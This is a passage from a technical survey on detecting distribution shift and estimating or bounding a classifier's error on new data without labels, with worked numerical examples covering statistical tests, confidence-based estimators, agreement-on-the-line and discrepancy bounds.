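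| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on f's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared test on f's labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The compressed images in the last row came from an untrained neural network that reduced each image to 32 numbers. Tests on the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier did best overall, although the theory behind them assumes label shift and most of the simulated shifts were of other kinds. The domain classifier was nearly useless on small samples, as expected from the trade-off between training and testing. Even the best method missed many shifts. With 1,000 images, it detected 40% of the cases in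 which images of one class had been removed, and with 10,000 images it still detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with three of the original methods and got detection rates that differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They divided the rows into 50 segments, added an artificial label column and changed how the labels depended on the features in some segments. The tests covered the labels as well as the features, so someone without labels could not run them in this form.

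Three of the five tests flagged nearly every segment, whether or not it had changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute the KS test's failure to columns that resemble identification numbers, combined with sampling the first rows instead of random ones. A fast approximation to MMD did much better after they had set its threshold on unchanged segments. It flagged 80% of the changed segments and 3% of the unchanged ones when the change was large. No test could reliably distinguish changed segments from unchanged ones when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

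*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tests methods for detecting natural shifts between collections of aerial photographs. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 98% on its own collection to 84% on another. Almansour and Tonguz ran tests from two open-source libraries on groups of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with larger groups, but one test already had a high detection rate with 16 images, while another still had a low one. These rates count only groups from the new collection, so they don't measure how often the tests would flag unchanged data. Methods that judge each image separately were faster but much weaker. To catch 95% of the images from the new collection, they also had to flag more than 80% of those from the old one.

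### What a richer class costs

Adding distinguishers to G never lowers the fooling distance, so a richer class can reveal more shifts. It also generally needs more data and includes more rules unrelated to the model's errors, such as rules about identification numbers or ninth decimal digits. With enough data, a test using a richer class will therefore flag more harmless changes.

A large distance does not always mean a large error. Two shifts of the one-dimensional example, in which f is wrong only between 0.40 and 0.42, show why.

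- *Easy to see and harmless.* All inputs crowd into [0.5, 1], where f makes no mistakes. The fooling distance for thresholds is 0.5. Ten target inputs are enough to notice the change, because ten source inputs would all exceed 0.5 less than once in 1,000 times.
- *Hard to see and harmful.* A tenth of the inputs move into the narrow strip between 0.40 and 0.42, and the rest stay uniform. The error of f rises almost sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.118, but the fooling distance for thresholds is only 0.058. By the d/ε² rule, detecting it takes about 300 examples, with constants left out.

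Intervals do better than thresholds on the harmful shift. The interval from 0.40 to 0.42 gives a distance of 0.098, and the rule gives a sample size of about 210, despite the higher VC dimension. That distance equals the total variation distance, so a class richer than intervals would require more examples without increasing it. It also equals the rise in error, because the interval is exactly the region where f is wrong. Nobody can identify that region without the true labels, so tests aimed at harm need further assumptions.

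The same contrast appears with real images. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and the p-value for the difference was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the shift did no noticeable harm. A tiny p-value can come from a large difference or from a large sample. With a million held-out examples, an accuracy of only 50.1% is enough for a domain classifier to detect a shift, so the estimated distance is more useful than the p-value for judging the shift's size.

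Adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but are designed to cause errors. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, Pullu and colleagues detected none of these shifts using KS tests on pixels and 7% using MMD on pixels. In the original study, KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83% with the same number of images, averaged over both collections. Those tests use a far smaller class of distinguishers than MMD on pixels, but one that depends on the model's output for each image.

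## Estimating target accuracy as a single number

Tests on the outputs of the deployed model f can show that the outputs have changed, but not how many are wrong. Several methods estimate the error from these outputs. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and return the most probable class. The probability of the returned class is the classifier's *confidence*, which is available for every target input. No estimator works for every kind of shift, so each of these methods is right only under some condition, which usually nobody can confirm without target labels.

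### Estimates from confidence

*Average confidence* (AC) estimates f's accuracy on the target as its mean confidence there. *Difference of confidences* (DoC) takes the accuracy measured on the source and adds the change in mean confidence from source to target. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses a threshold t so that the share of source inputs with confidence below t equals the source error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs with confidence below t.

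Suppose f has these confidences on ten source inputs and ten target inputs. The source labels show that f is wrong on the two inputs in bold, so its source error is 20%.

| | Confidence, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, **0.92**, 0.86, 0.72, **0.66** |
| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87, 0.70, 0.65, 0.58, 0.53 |

- AC: the target confidences average 0.80, so the estimated error is 20%.
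- DoC: mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so the estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the estimated error is 30%.
- ATC: two of the ten source inputs must lie below the threshold, so t can be any value between 0.72 and 0.86. Four target inputs lie below it, so the estimated error is 40%.

AC's estimate is correct if f's mean confidence on the target equals its accuracy there. This holds if f is *calibrated* on the target, meaning that it is right on 70% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.7, and likewise for other values. In the example, f's mean confidence on the source is 10 percentage points above its accuracy, so there is little reason to trust AC on the target. DoC requires only that this gap is the same in both domains.

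ATC's estimate is correct if the number of mistakes above the threshold equals the number of correct labels below it. The choice of t ensures this on the source, where the mistake at 0.92 cancels out the correct label at 0.72, but the two numbers may differ on the target.

*Temperature scaling* can reduce overconfidence by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled source data, before they are converted to probabilities. If mean confidence on the source then equals accuracy there, AC and DoC give the same estimate. In Garg and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced AC's average error from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But a model calibrated on the source is often overconfident on the target.

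Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple setting where f relies partly on a *spurious feature*, one that is correlated with the label on the source but may not be elsewhere. Suppose each input contains real evidence for its correct label, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 10. The spurious feature adds 4 when it points to the correct label and subtracts 4 when it points to the wrong one. f is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence grows with the total's absolute value.

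When the cue misleads, f is wrong if the real evidence is below 4, which happens 40% of the time. If the cue misleads on a tenth of source inputs, the source error is 4%. The matching threshold is a total of size 2, because totals between −2 and 2 occur only when the cue misleads and the real evidence is between 2 and 6, which is again 40% of misleading cases. If the cue misleads on half of the target inputs, the error rises to 20%, and ATC's estimate is 20%. But if the real evidence is also weaker on the target, varying only between 0 and 5, the error is 40% and ATC's estimate is 30%.

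The table shows the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in the 2022 tests after temperature scaling.

| Shift | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, other collections of digits | 14.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes of each class | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

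ATC was the most accurate on all four, but an average error of 18 points is too large for most uses. In the last row, the target contains subtypes that were missing from the source, so the source labels provide no direct evidence about them.

### Disagreement between two training runs

Training the same neural network twice on the same data gives two different classifiers, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two such classifiers disagree on new inputs about as often as each one is wrong. Across 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in different random orders, the average test error was 33.5% and the average disagreement between two networks was 30.2%. This was surprising, because two classifiers that are each wrong on a third of inputs could disagree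 on anywhere from none to two thirds of them.

Their explanation is calibration, this time of the whole collection of possible training runs. Consider all inputs to which 80% of runs give the label 1 and 20% give the label 0. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

If the collection is calibrated, 80% of these inputs have label 1. A random run then wrongly answers 0 on 0.8 × 0.2 of them and wrongly answers 1 on 0.2 × 0.8, so its error is also 32%. The same calculation works for every other split of the runs, so disagreement equals error overall. If only 60% of these inputs have label 1, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, but disagreement stays at 32%.

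The proof holds even when the target differs from the source, as long as calibration holds on the target. Jiang and colleagues tested this on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for all but three pairs of source and target, such as photographs and sketches.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on the target requires target labels, and with those labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes images from another source. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it worsened as disagreement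 grew. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement remained informative, but calibration does not explain why.

In the 2022 tests by Garg and colleagues, the estimate from two runs was off by an average of 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.4 on MNIST.

### Lines through many models

With many models instead of two, it is possible to look for a pattern in how their accuracy changes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on labelled data from both domains. They converted the accuracies with the *probit* function Φ⁻¹, which expresses a percentage as a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. They then fitted a straight line,

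Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

The fit was often nearly perfect. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer version of that dataset. For ImageNet and its newer version, R² was 0.996. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of source data moved it along the same line. Anyone who knows a and b can therefore calculate a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but finding a and b this way requires target labels.

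In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for target labels by using *agreement*, which is 1 minus disagreement. They computed agreement for pairs of neural networks on the source and on the target, applied the same probit conversion and fitted a line. When the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The user can therefore fit a and b to the agreements and apply them to f's source accuracy.

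The first two columns of figures below come from Baek and colleagues. The last two use their fitted lines to predict the target accuracy of a model that is 90% accurate on the source.

| Target | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Prediction, accuracy line | Prediction, agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 81% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 76% | 80% |
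| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 80% | 81% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.263 | 0.226 | – | – |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 0.738 | 0.424 | – | – |

If the R² for agreement is low, the accuracies probably don't lie on a line either. Users can compute this R² without any target labels. When agreement did follow a line, the full method's estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true error on average.

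Source accuracy can be a poor guide to target accuracy when the two are not linearly related, as in Camelyon17. The task is to recognise tumours in images of lymph tissue from hospitals that stain and scan their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals, Miller and colleagues found target accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, up to 95%.

### Depending on a family of models

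Estimating accuracy from a line requires a set of models trained for the same task that differ in accuracy. A hospital that buys a single proprietary model, such as Epic's, has no such set and cannot retrain the product to make one. The hospital can still use AC, DoC or ATC if the product reports probabilities.

The models in the set also have to be similar to f. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. Pairs of random forests, linear models or nearest-neighbour classifiers often had agreements on a line too, but it differed from the accuracy line. Using the slope of the agreement line for a random forest would therefore give a wrong accuracy estimate, even with a high R².

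Pretraining on other data can also change the line. Miller and colleagues found that on iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. On CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, both groups followed the same line.

This matters for *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data that users then *fine-tune*, or train further, for a particular task. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model start from the same weights, so they might make the same mistakes and disagree too rarely. Jiang and colleagues expected this, but on their photographs and drawings, pre-trained networks often matched disagreement to error better than networks trained from scratch. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report in *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) that later work extended agreement-on-the-line to foundation models, but they consider it too expensive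 for continuous monitoring because it requires running several models on the data.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, try to reuse one set of reference models to evaluate every new model. They create many artificially shifted data sets with known labels and record each reference model's accuracy on them. They then train an evaluator on these records to predict accuracy from statistics that describe the shift, and the evaluator adapts to models it has not seen. This avoids training a new family of models each time, but assumes that a new model responds to shifts much as the reference models did.

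Sometimes the user only needs to know which of several models will do best on the target. If target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy, it is the model that does best on the source. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) tested this with six foundation models recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays from another hospital. Ranking the models by source AUROC gave the correct order when 7,506 labelled source images were used for testing. The average correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell to 0.61 with only 50 images. A score that also used the unlabelled target images reached 0.68.

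### Lines that slope downward

A line can also slope downward, so that models with higher accuracy on the source have lower accuracy on the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant or spurious features as one cause. To fit wrong labels, a model has to rely on details unrelated to the correct answer. Relying on them may do little harm on the source but cause mistakes once their distribution changes.

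A spurious feature can reverse the slope even without wrong labels. Suppose a model that uses only the real signs of disease in an X-ray is 84% accurate in both domains, while a model that uses only a mark left by the scanner is 95% accurate on the source and 50% accurate on the target. Models that use the mark for some patients and the real signs for others fall in between, and they lose about three points on the target for each point they gain on the source.

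Pooling different groups of patients can hide this reversal. If the mark is unreliable for a tenth of target patients and works as before for the rest, the model that uses only the mark has an overall target accuracy of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, while the model that uses the real signs still has 84%. The line across all target patients now slopes upward, yet for a tenth of them the seemingly better model is no better than chance. Fitting a separate line for each group would reveal the problem, but this requires labels and knowing which groups to separate.

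Baek and colleagues left downward slopes for later study, so their results don't show whether agreement alone would give a warning in such cases.

### Estimators from 2026

Three methods from 2026 add information that the earlier estimators don't use. Entropic Projection Alignment, by Amoukou and colleagues, uses the input features. It reweights the source examples to match the target's binned data. Source example i gets a weight proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)), where Φ(xᵢ) records which bins the example falls into and ξ contains one adjustable number per bin. The values of ξ come from solving an optimisation problem with a single minimum, which a computer can find quickly. The estimate is f's weighted error on the source examples.

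Amoukou and colleagues tested it on 292 artificial shifts in tables of income, credit and health data. They created each shift by splitting the data into two parts by the value of one feature. The source contained one part plus 10% of the other, and the target contained the remaining 90%. They measured error as the gap between f's predicted probability and the true label. For shifts that raised this error by 11 to 21 percentage points, the estimates were off by 0.9 points on average. The next best method was off by 1.7 points and took about 7.5 minutes per shift, compared with 5 seconds for theirs.

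These shifts suit a weighting method, because the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and the 10% share guarantees some overlap. In a harder test, label frequencies also changed. For the largest of those shifts, the average error was 6.4 points, compared with 22.2 for the next best method.

Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, brings in an outside model. The reference is CLIP, a foundation model that scores how well an image matches a written description, such as the name of a class. FRAP works in four steps:

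1. Convert CLIP's scores to probabilities, using the temperature that makes them most similar to f's probabilities on the target.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the model with higher confidence.
3. Score each image by how closely f's probabilities match this average.
4. Apply ATC to these scores instead of to f's confidence.

Across 18 sets of shifts, FRAP's estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 6.7 for COTT, the best earlier method. The average error was 8.5 points for ATC, 12.3 for AC and 14.9 for estimates from two training runs. FRAP was the best method on six of the 18 sets. Its average error was 2.1 points on new CIFAR-10 images but 12.4 on MNIST, where AC's was 2.0.

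When Li and colleagues also replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of the improvement. Treating CLIP's labels as the truth gave an error of 10.3 points, so combining the two models works better than relying on CLIP's labels alone.

The same estimator can have very different errors in different studies. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, one version of ATC was off by 2.9 points in Garg and colleagues' tests and by 12.7 in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues included models saved at different stages of training, which may explain some of the gap. A low average error in a published table is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work for a particular f.

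Language models need a different measure of confidence, because they produce an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a new set of probabilities for each token. Entropy Sentinel, the method of Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, computes the *entropy* of the 20 most probable tokens at each step:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. The method summarises the entropies over a whole answer in a few statistics, such as their average and maximum. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns these statistics into a probability that the answer is correct. The estimated accuracy on a new set of questions is the average of these probabilities.

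Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten benchmarks of mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. They trained the classifier on one easy and one very hard benchmark and estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. When they trained it on two benchmarks of medium difficulty instead, the average error ranged from 9 to 19 points. The choice of labelled questions mattered more than the choice of classifier. Depending on the model, the typical error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 with four.

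The simpler ATC often did better. When applied to the highest entropy in each answer, it had a median error of 8 points over all choices of training benchmarks, compared with 13 for the trained classifier. With the pair of easy and very hard benchmarks, both had a median error of 9 points. Unlike ATC, the classifier can also learn from graded scores. But on open-ended requests from real users, its estimates closely followed another language model's grades for only four of the nine models.

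### Shared mistakes and misplaced confidence

In the one-dimensional example, all the estimators that use only f's confidence or its agreement with similar models can miss a very large error. If the correct label changes back to 0 for inputs above 1, f is wrong on half of the target. Suppose f's confidence grows with an input's distance from its cut-off at 0.42, as it does in many simple classifiers. The source error is 2%, so ATC sets its threshold so that the 2% of source inputs closest to the cut-off, those between 0.41 and 0.43, fall below it. All target inputs are above 0.5, so ATC estimates a target error of zero. Mean confidence is higher on the target than on the source, so AC and DoC don't indicate a problem either. A second training run that learned a cut-off of 0.39 would agree with f on every target input.

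Models trained on the same data can easily share a mistake like this. Two models that rely on the scanner mark agree on every target patient, and both are wrong on half of them. Li and colleagues point out that agreement can increase while predictions are consistently wrong. An outside reference such as CLIP helps only if its mistakes differ from f's.

Ordinary training runs produce only some members of the source-consistent set, often ones that resemble each other. If H contains intervals as well as thresholds, the set includes models that label everything above 1 as 0, but repeatedly training threshold models would never produce one. An upper bound on the target error has to allow for these models if it is to hold whichever model in H is correct.

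## Bounding the target error by a discrepancy between domains

Because disagreement needs no labels, anyone with inputs from both domains can measure how much it changes from source to target. The classical upper bound on target error rests on this change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier f in a model class H satisfies

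err(f; Q) ≤ err(f; P) + disc(P, Q) + λ.

Let dis_P(h, h′) be the disagreement between h and h′ on source inputs, and dis_Q(h, h′) their disagreement on target inputs. The *discrepancy* is the largest change in disagreement for any two classifiers in H:

disc(P, Q) = the maximum over h and h′ in H of |dis_Q(h, h′) − dis_P(h, h′)|.

The *joint error* λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier in H can reach on the two domains:

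λ = the minimum over h in H of err(h; P) + err(h; Q).

Ben-David and colleagues write the bound using the *HΔH-divergence*, which is twice the discrepancy, so their formula contains half the divergence. HΔH is the collection of regions where two members of H disagree.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that reaches λ.

1. If f is wrong on a target input, then either f disagrees with h* there or h* is wrong too. So err(f; Q) ≤ dis_Q(f, h*) + err(h*; Q).
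2. By the definition of the discrepancy, dis_Q(f, h*) ≤ dis_P(f, h*) + disc(P, Q).
3. If f and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So dis_P(f, h*) ≤ err(f; P) + err(h*; P).

Combining the steps gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ.

In the one-dimensional example, two thresholds disagree on the interval between their cut-offs. The probability of the interval from 0 to 0.5 changes by 0.5 between the domains, which equals the total variation distance, so the discrepancy is also 0.5. If the threshold rule holds throughout, the cut-off at 0.4 is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The bound is then 0.02 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.52, while f's actual target error is 0.

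For other shifts the bound is exact. When a tenth of the inputs move into the strip between 0.40 and 0.42, the discrepancy is 0.098, the same as the rise in f's error, so the bound equals f's true error of 0.118.

### Measuring the terms

Labelled source data give the source error, and unlabelled data give an estimate of the discrepancy. To allow for chance differences between samples, Ben-David and colleagues add

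4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, d the VC dimension of H and δ the tolerated chance of failure. With δ = 5%, keeping this term below 0.1 takes

- about 42,000 inputs from each domain for thresholds (d = 1),
- about 100 million for linear rules on 1,600 features (d = 1,601),
- about 80 billion for a class with d = 1,000,000.

The numbers are far larger than those from the d/ε² rule because they include the constants and a logarithm.

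Even with unlimited data, finding the largest change in disagreement is hard. Ben-David and colleagues instead trained a linear domain classifier to separate Amazon reviews of two kinds of product, and used its accuracy as a measure of distance. Training may not find the best domain classifier, so this distance can be too small to give a valid bound. It still tracked how much accuracy a sentiment classifier, which tells positive reviews from negative ones, lost between one kind of product and another. But for book and DVD reviews, with clothing as the target, the distance alone was well above 1/2, and they did not offer the resulting curves as estimates of the error.

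The joint error λ is a more basic problem because it cannot be determined from the available data. If the correct label in the one-dimensional example drops back to 0 above 1, the best threshold for both domains is still 0.4, but it is wrong on half of the target. This raises λ from 0 to 0.5 and the bound from 0.52 to 1.02, yet the available data are the same in both cases. Measuring λ requires the target error of h*, and anyone with enough target labels for that could measure f's error directly.

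In practice, people assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues did so for the reviews because a single classifier that gives positive words a high weight probably works well for all products. No test on unlabelled data can confirm that λ is small.

### Two ways to account for the labels

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the discrepancy to other measures of error, such as squared error for numerical predictions. They also used Rademacher complexity instead of VC dimension when estimating it, which can make the allowance for sampling error much smaller.

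Their bound treats the labels differently. Let h_P be the member of H with the lowest source error and h_Q the member with the lowest target error. Then

err(f; Q) ≤ err(h_Q; Q) + dis_P(f, h_P) + disc(P, Q) + dis_P(h_P, h_Q).

Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best classifier, f, is wrong on 10% of inputs in each domain, and the discrepancy is zero. The classical bound on f's target error is then 10% + 20% = 30%, because λ adds the unavoidable 10% error twice more, once for each domain. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is 10%, which is f's actual target error.

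Their bound can also be looser than the classical one. Suppose h_P is perfect on the source and wrong on 1% of the target, while h_Q is perfect on the target but disagrees with h_P on 40% of the source. If f is h_P, the classical bound is the discrepancy plus at most 1%, and theirs is the discrepancy plus 40%. In the one-dimensional example, both bounds are 0.52. Both require target labels, because nobody can identify h_Q without them.

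Other bounds replace λ with a direct comparison of the correct labels in the two domains. Wang and Mao (2024) note in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* that λ can be very pessimistic when the labelling changes, and show that the error of one domain's labelling rule on the other domain can replace it. Chen and Xia (2026) object in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that comparing labelling rules makes no sense where only one domain has inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the source has no inputs above 1, so it has no labelling rule there to compare with the target's.

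Chen and Xia instead pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, using *optimal transport*, a method for turning one distribution into another while moving probability mass as short an average distance as possible. Their bound adds two terms to the source error. The first grows with the average distance between paired inputs and with how much the model's output can change over a given distance, and the second grows with the average difference between the labels of paired inputs. Both terms are well defined even when the domains do not overlap, but estimating the second requires labels from both domains.

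### Fixing the deployed model

The classical discrepancy considers every pair of classifiers in H, although the proof only uses pairs that include f. It also counts decreases in disagreement, which the proof doesn't need. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states a version that drops both:

disc_f(P, Q) = the maximum over h in H of dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h).

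In the one-dimensional example, a rival with its cut-off at 1.5 gives the largest value. It labels every target input 0, so it disagrees with f on all of the target and 58% of the source. The difference is 0.42, and the bound falls from 0.52 to 0.02 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.44. The improvement comes entirely from holding f fixed. Ignoring decreases in disagreement changes nothing here, although Wang and Mao found that counting them led to overestimates of the shift in their image experiments.

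Most of the remaining gap arises because the bound allows this rival to be the true labeling function. The source labels rule it out, since it is wrong on 60% of source inputs, but the discrepancy doesn't use labels. Restricting the maximum to classifiers that fit the source would exclude it. The other 0.02 of the gap is f's source error, which the bound includes even though those mistakes all lie between 0.40 and 0.42, where the target has no inputs.

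Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, add that the true labelling rule is not chosen to maximise f's error. In their example, a straight line can perfectly separate two groups of points. The discrepancy is then 1, its maximum, and the classical bound is vacuous, even if f would be right on at least half of the target under every simple rule that fits the source labels.

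### Richer and poorer classes

As with the fooling distance, a richer class never lowers the discrepancy and generally needs more data. But it also contains more candidates for h*, so it never raises λ. The table shows both effects in the one-dimensional example, using the discrepancy for fixed f. The poorest class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". It does not contain f, but this version of the bound does not require it to.

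| Model class | disc_f | λ if labels above 1 stay 1 | Bound | λ if they drop to 0 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| Thresholds | 0.42 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Intervals | 0.50 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| *Actual error of f* | | | *0* | | *0.5* |

If the labels stay 1, thresholds give the best bound, and both the poorer and the richer class give worse bounds. If the labels drop to 0, intervals give by far the best bound, which is close to f's actual error.

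Someone without target labels can't tell which case applies or compute λ, so in practice they set λ to 0. With thresholds, the reported bound is then 0.44 in both cases, which is too low if the labels drop, because f's error is 0.5 in that case. With intervals, the reported bound is 0.52, which is valid in both cases. The richer class raises the reported bound by 0.08 but makes it much safer to assume that λ is 0.

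### Bounds on neural networks

Published bounds for neural networks have mostly inspired training methods, and few researchers have computed them. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound on data. Even under covariate shift with full overlap, 22 of the 25 contained a term, usually λ or something similar, that nobody can estimate without target labels. Many also required a maximum over all networks in a class. Training networks to search for that maximum gives a value that may be too low, so the result is not a valid upper bound.

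Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on two tasks. In one, networks classified digits as 0–4 or 5–9 in a mixture of plain and coloured images. In the other, they identified chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. Both tasks satisfied covariate shift by design, and no input was more than about 11 times as likely in the target domain as in the source.

All four were *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution over networks. The allowance for limited data grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, between a distribution chosen beforehand (the *prior*) and the one used after training. The version with importance weights is

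average target error ≤ (weighted source error) / γ + β · (KL + log(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n),

where β is the largest weight, n the number of labelled source examples and γ a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose n is 50,000, γ is 1/2, δ is 5% and KL is 1,000. Without a shift, β is 1 and the last term is 0.04. With β = 11, the same term is 0.44, so a moderate shift can make a useful bound nearly worthless.

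With ordinary priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. Breitholtz and Johansson then trained each network for one pass over part of the source data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bounds on the rest, which made the KL term much smaller. The importance-weighted bound was no longer vacuous and was the tightest one computable without target labels. One other bound was slightly tighter, but it contains a term that requires those labels.

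These results depend on favourable conditions, since Breitholtz and Johansson built the domains to overlap and treated the importance weights as known exactly. The guarantee covers the average error over randomly drawn networks, so a hospital could not apply it directly to a single network.

Rosenfeld and Garg likewise describe the classical bounds as usually vacuous in real settings and often intractable to compute. *ODD* (2025), a paper on estimating performance under shift, concludes that the bounds usually can't be used directly because the divergence is hard to estimate.

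### A smaller discrepancy with a larger λ

The discrepancy depends on how much weight each source example gets. Mansour and colleagues suggested choosing weights that make the discrepancy small, then training on the weighted source data. For thresholds, the discrepancy is smallest when each source input's weight is the share of target inputs that lie between it and the next source input.

Like importance weighting, this method cannot make up for missing source inputs. If two members of H disagree on a region that has no source inputs, the discrepancy is at least the share of target inputs in that region. In the one-dimensional example, half of the target inputs lie above 1, where there are no source inputs, so no weighting brings the discrepancy below 0.5.

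When weighting reduces the discrepancy, it may also increase λ without this being noticeable. Suppose a tenth of source patients carry a genetic marker, all carriers are ill, and everyone else is healthy. In the target domain, every patient carries the marker but nobody is ill. The model f predicts illness exactly when the marker is present, so its error is 0% on the source and 100% on the target. Let H contain the four possible rules for predicting illness from the marker.

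| | Source error of f | Discrepancy | λ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Source weighted to carriers only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule "always healthy" is wrong on the original source only about the carriers, who are a tenth of the patients, and makes no errors on the target. After weighting, the source contains only ill carriers and the target only healthy ones, so every rule is wrong about all patients in one domain or the other. The full bound is 1 both before and after weighting, but its measurable part falls from 0.9 to 0, which would make f look safe to use.

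Stavropoulos warns that λ can rise by an arbitrary amount in this way. This can happen even under covariate shift. In the earlier example where importance weighting replaces a perfect threshold with one that is always wrong, the discrepancy also falls from about 0.9 to about 0 while λ rises from 0.1 to about 1.

Training a network to produce internal features that look alike in both domains carries the same risk, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) gives an example with two-dimensional inputs. A complicated mapping to one dimension matches the two domains perfectly and fits every source label, but it pairs each target class with the wrong source class, so the target error is 100%. A linear mapping matches the domains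 slightly less well but has the lowest possible target error.

Chuang and colleagues also varied the depth of the network's feature extractor. On reviews, photographs and handwritten digits, target error first fell and then rose as they added layers. When they transferred from plain to coloured digits, the deepest networks had a target error 19.8% above the best. Error on the source was much less sensitive to depth, so testing on the source would not have revealed the problem.

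### Shift multiaccuracy

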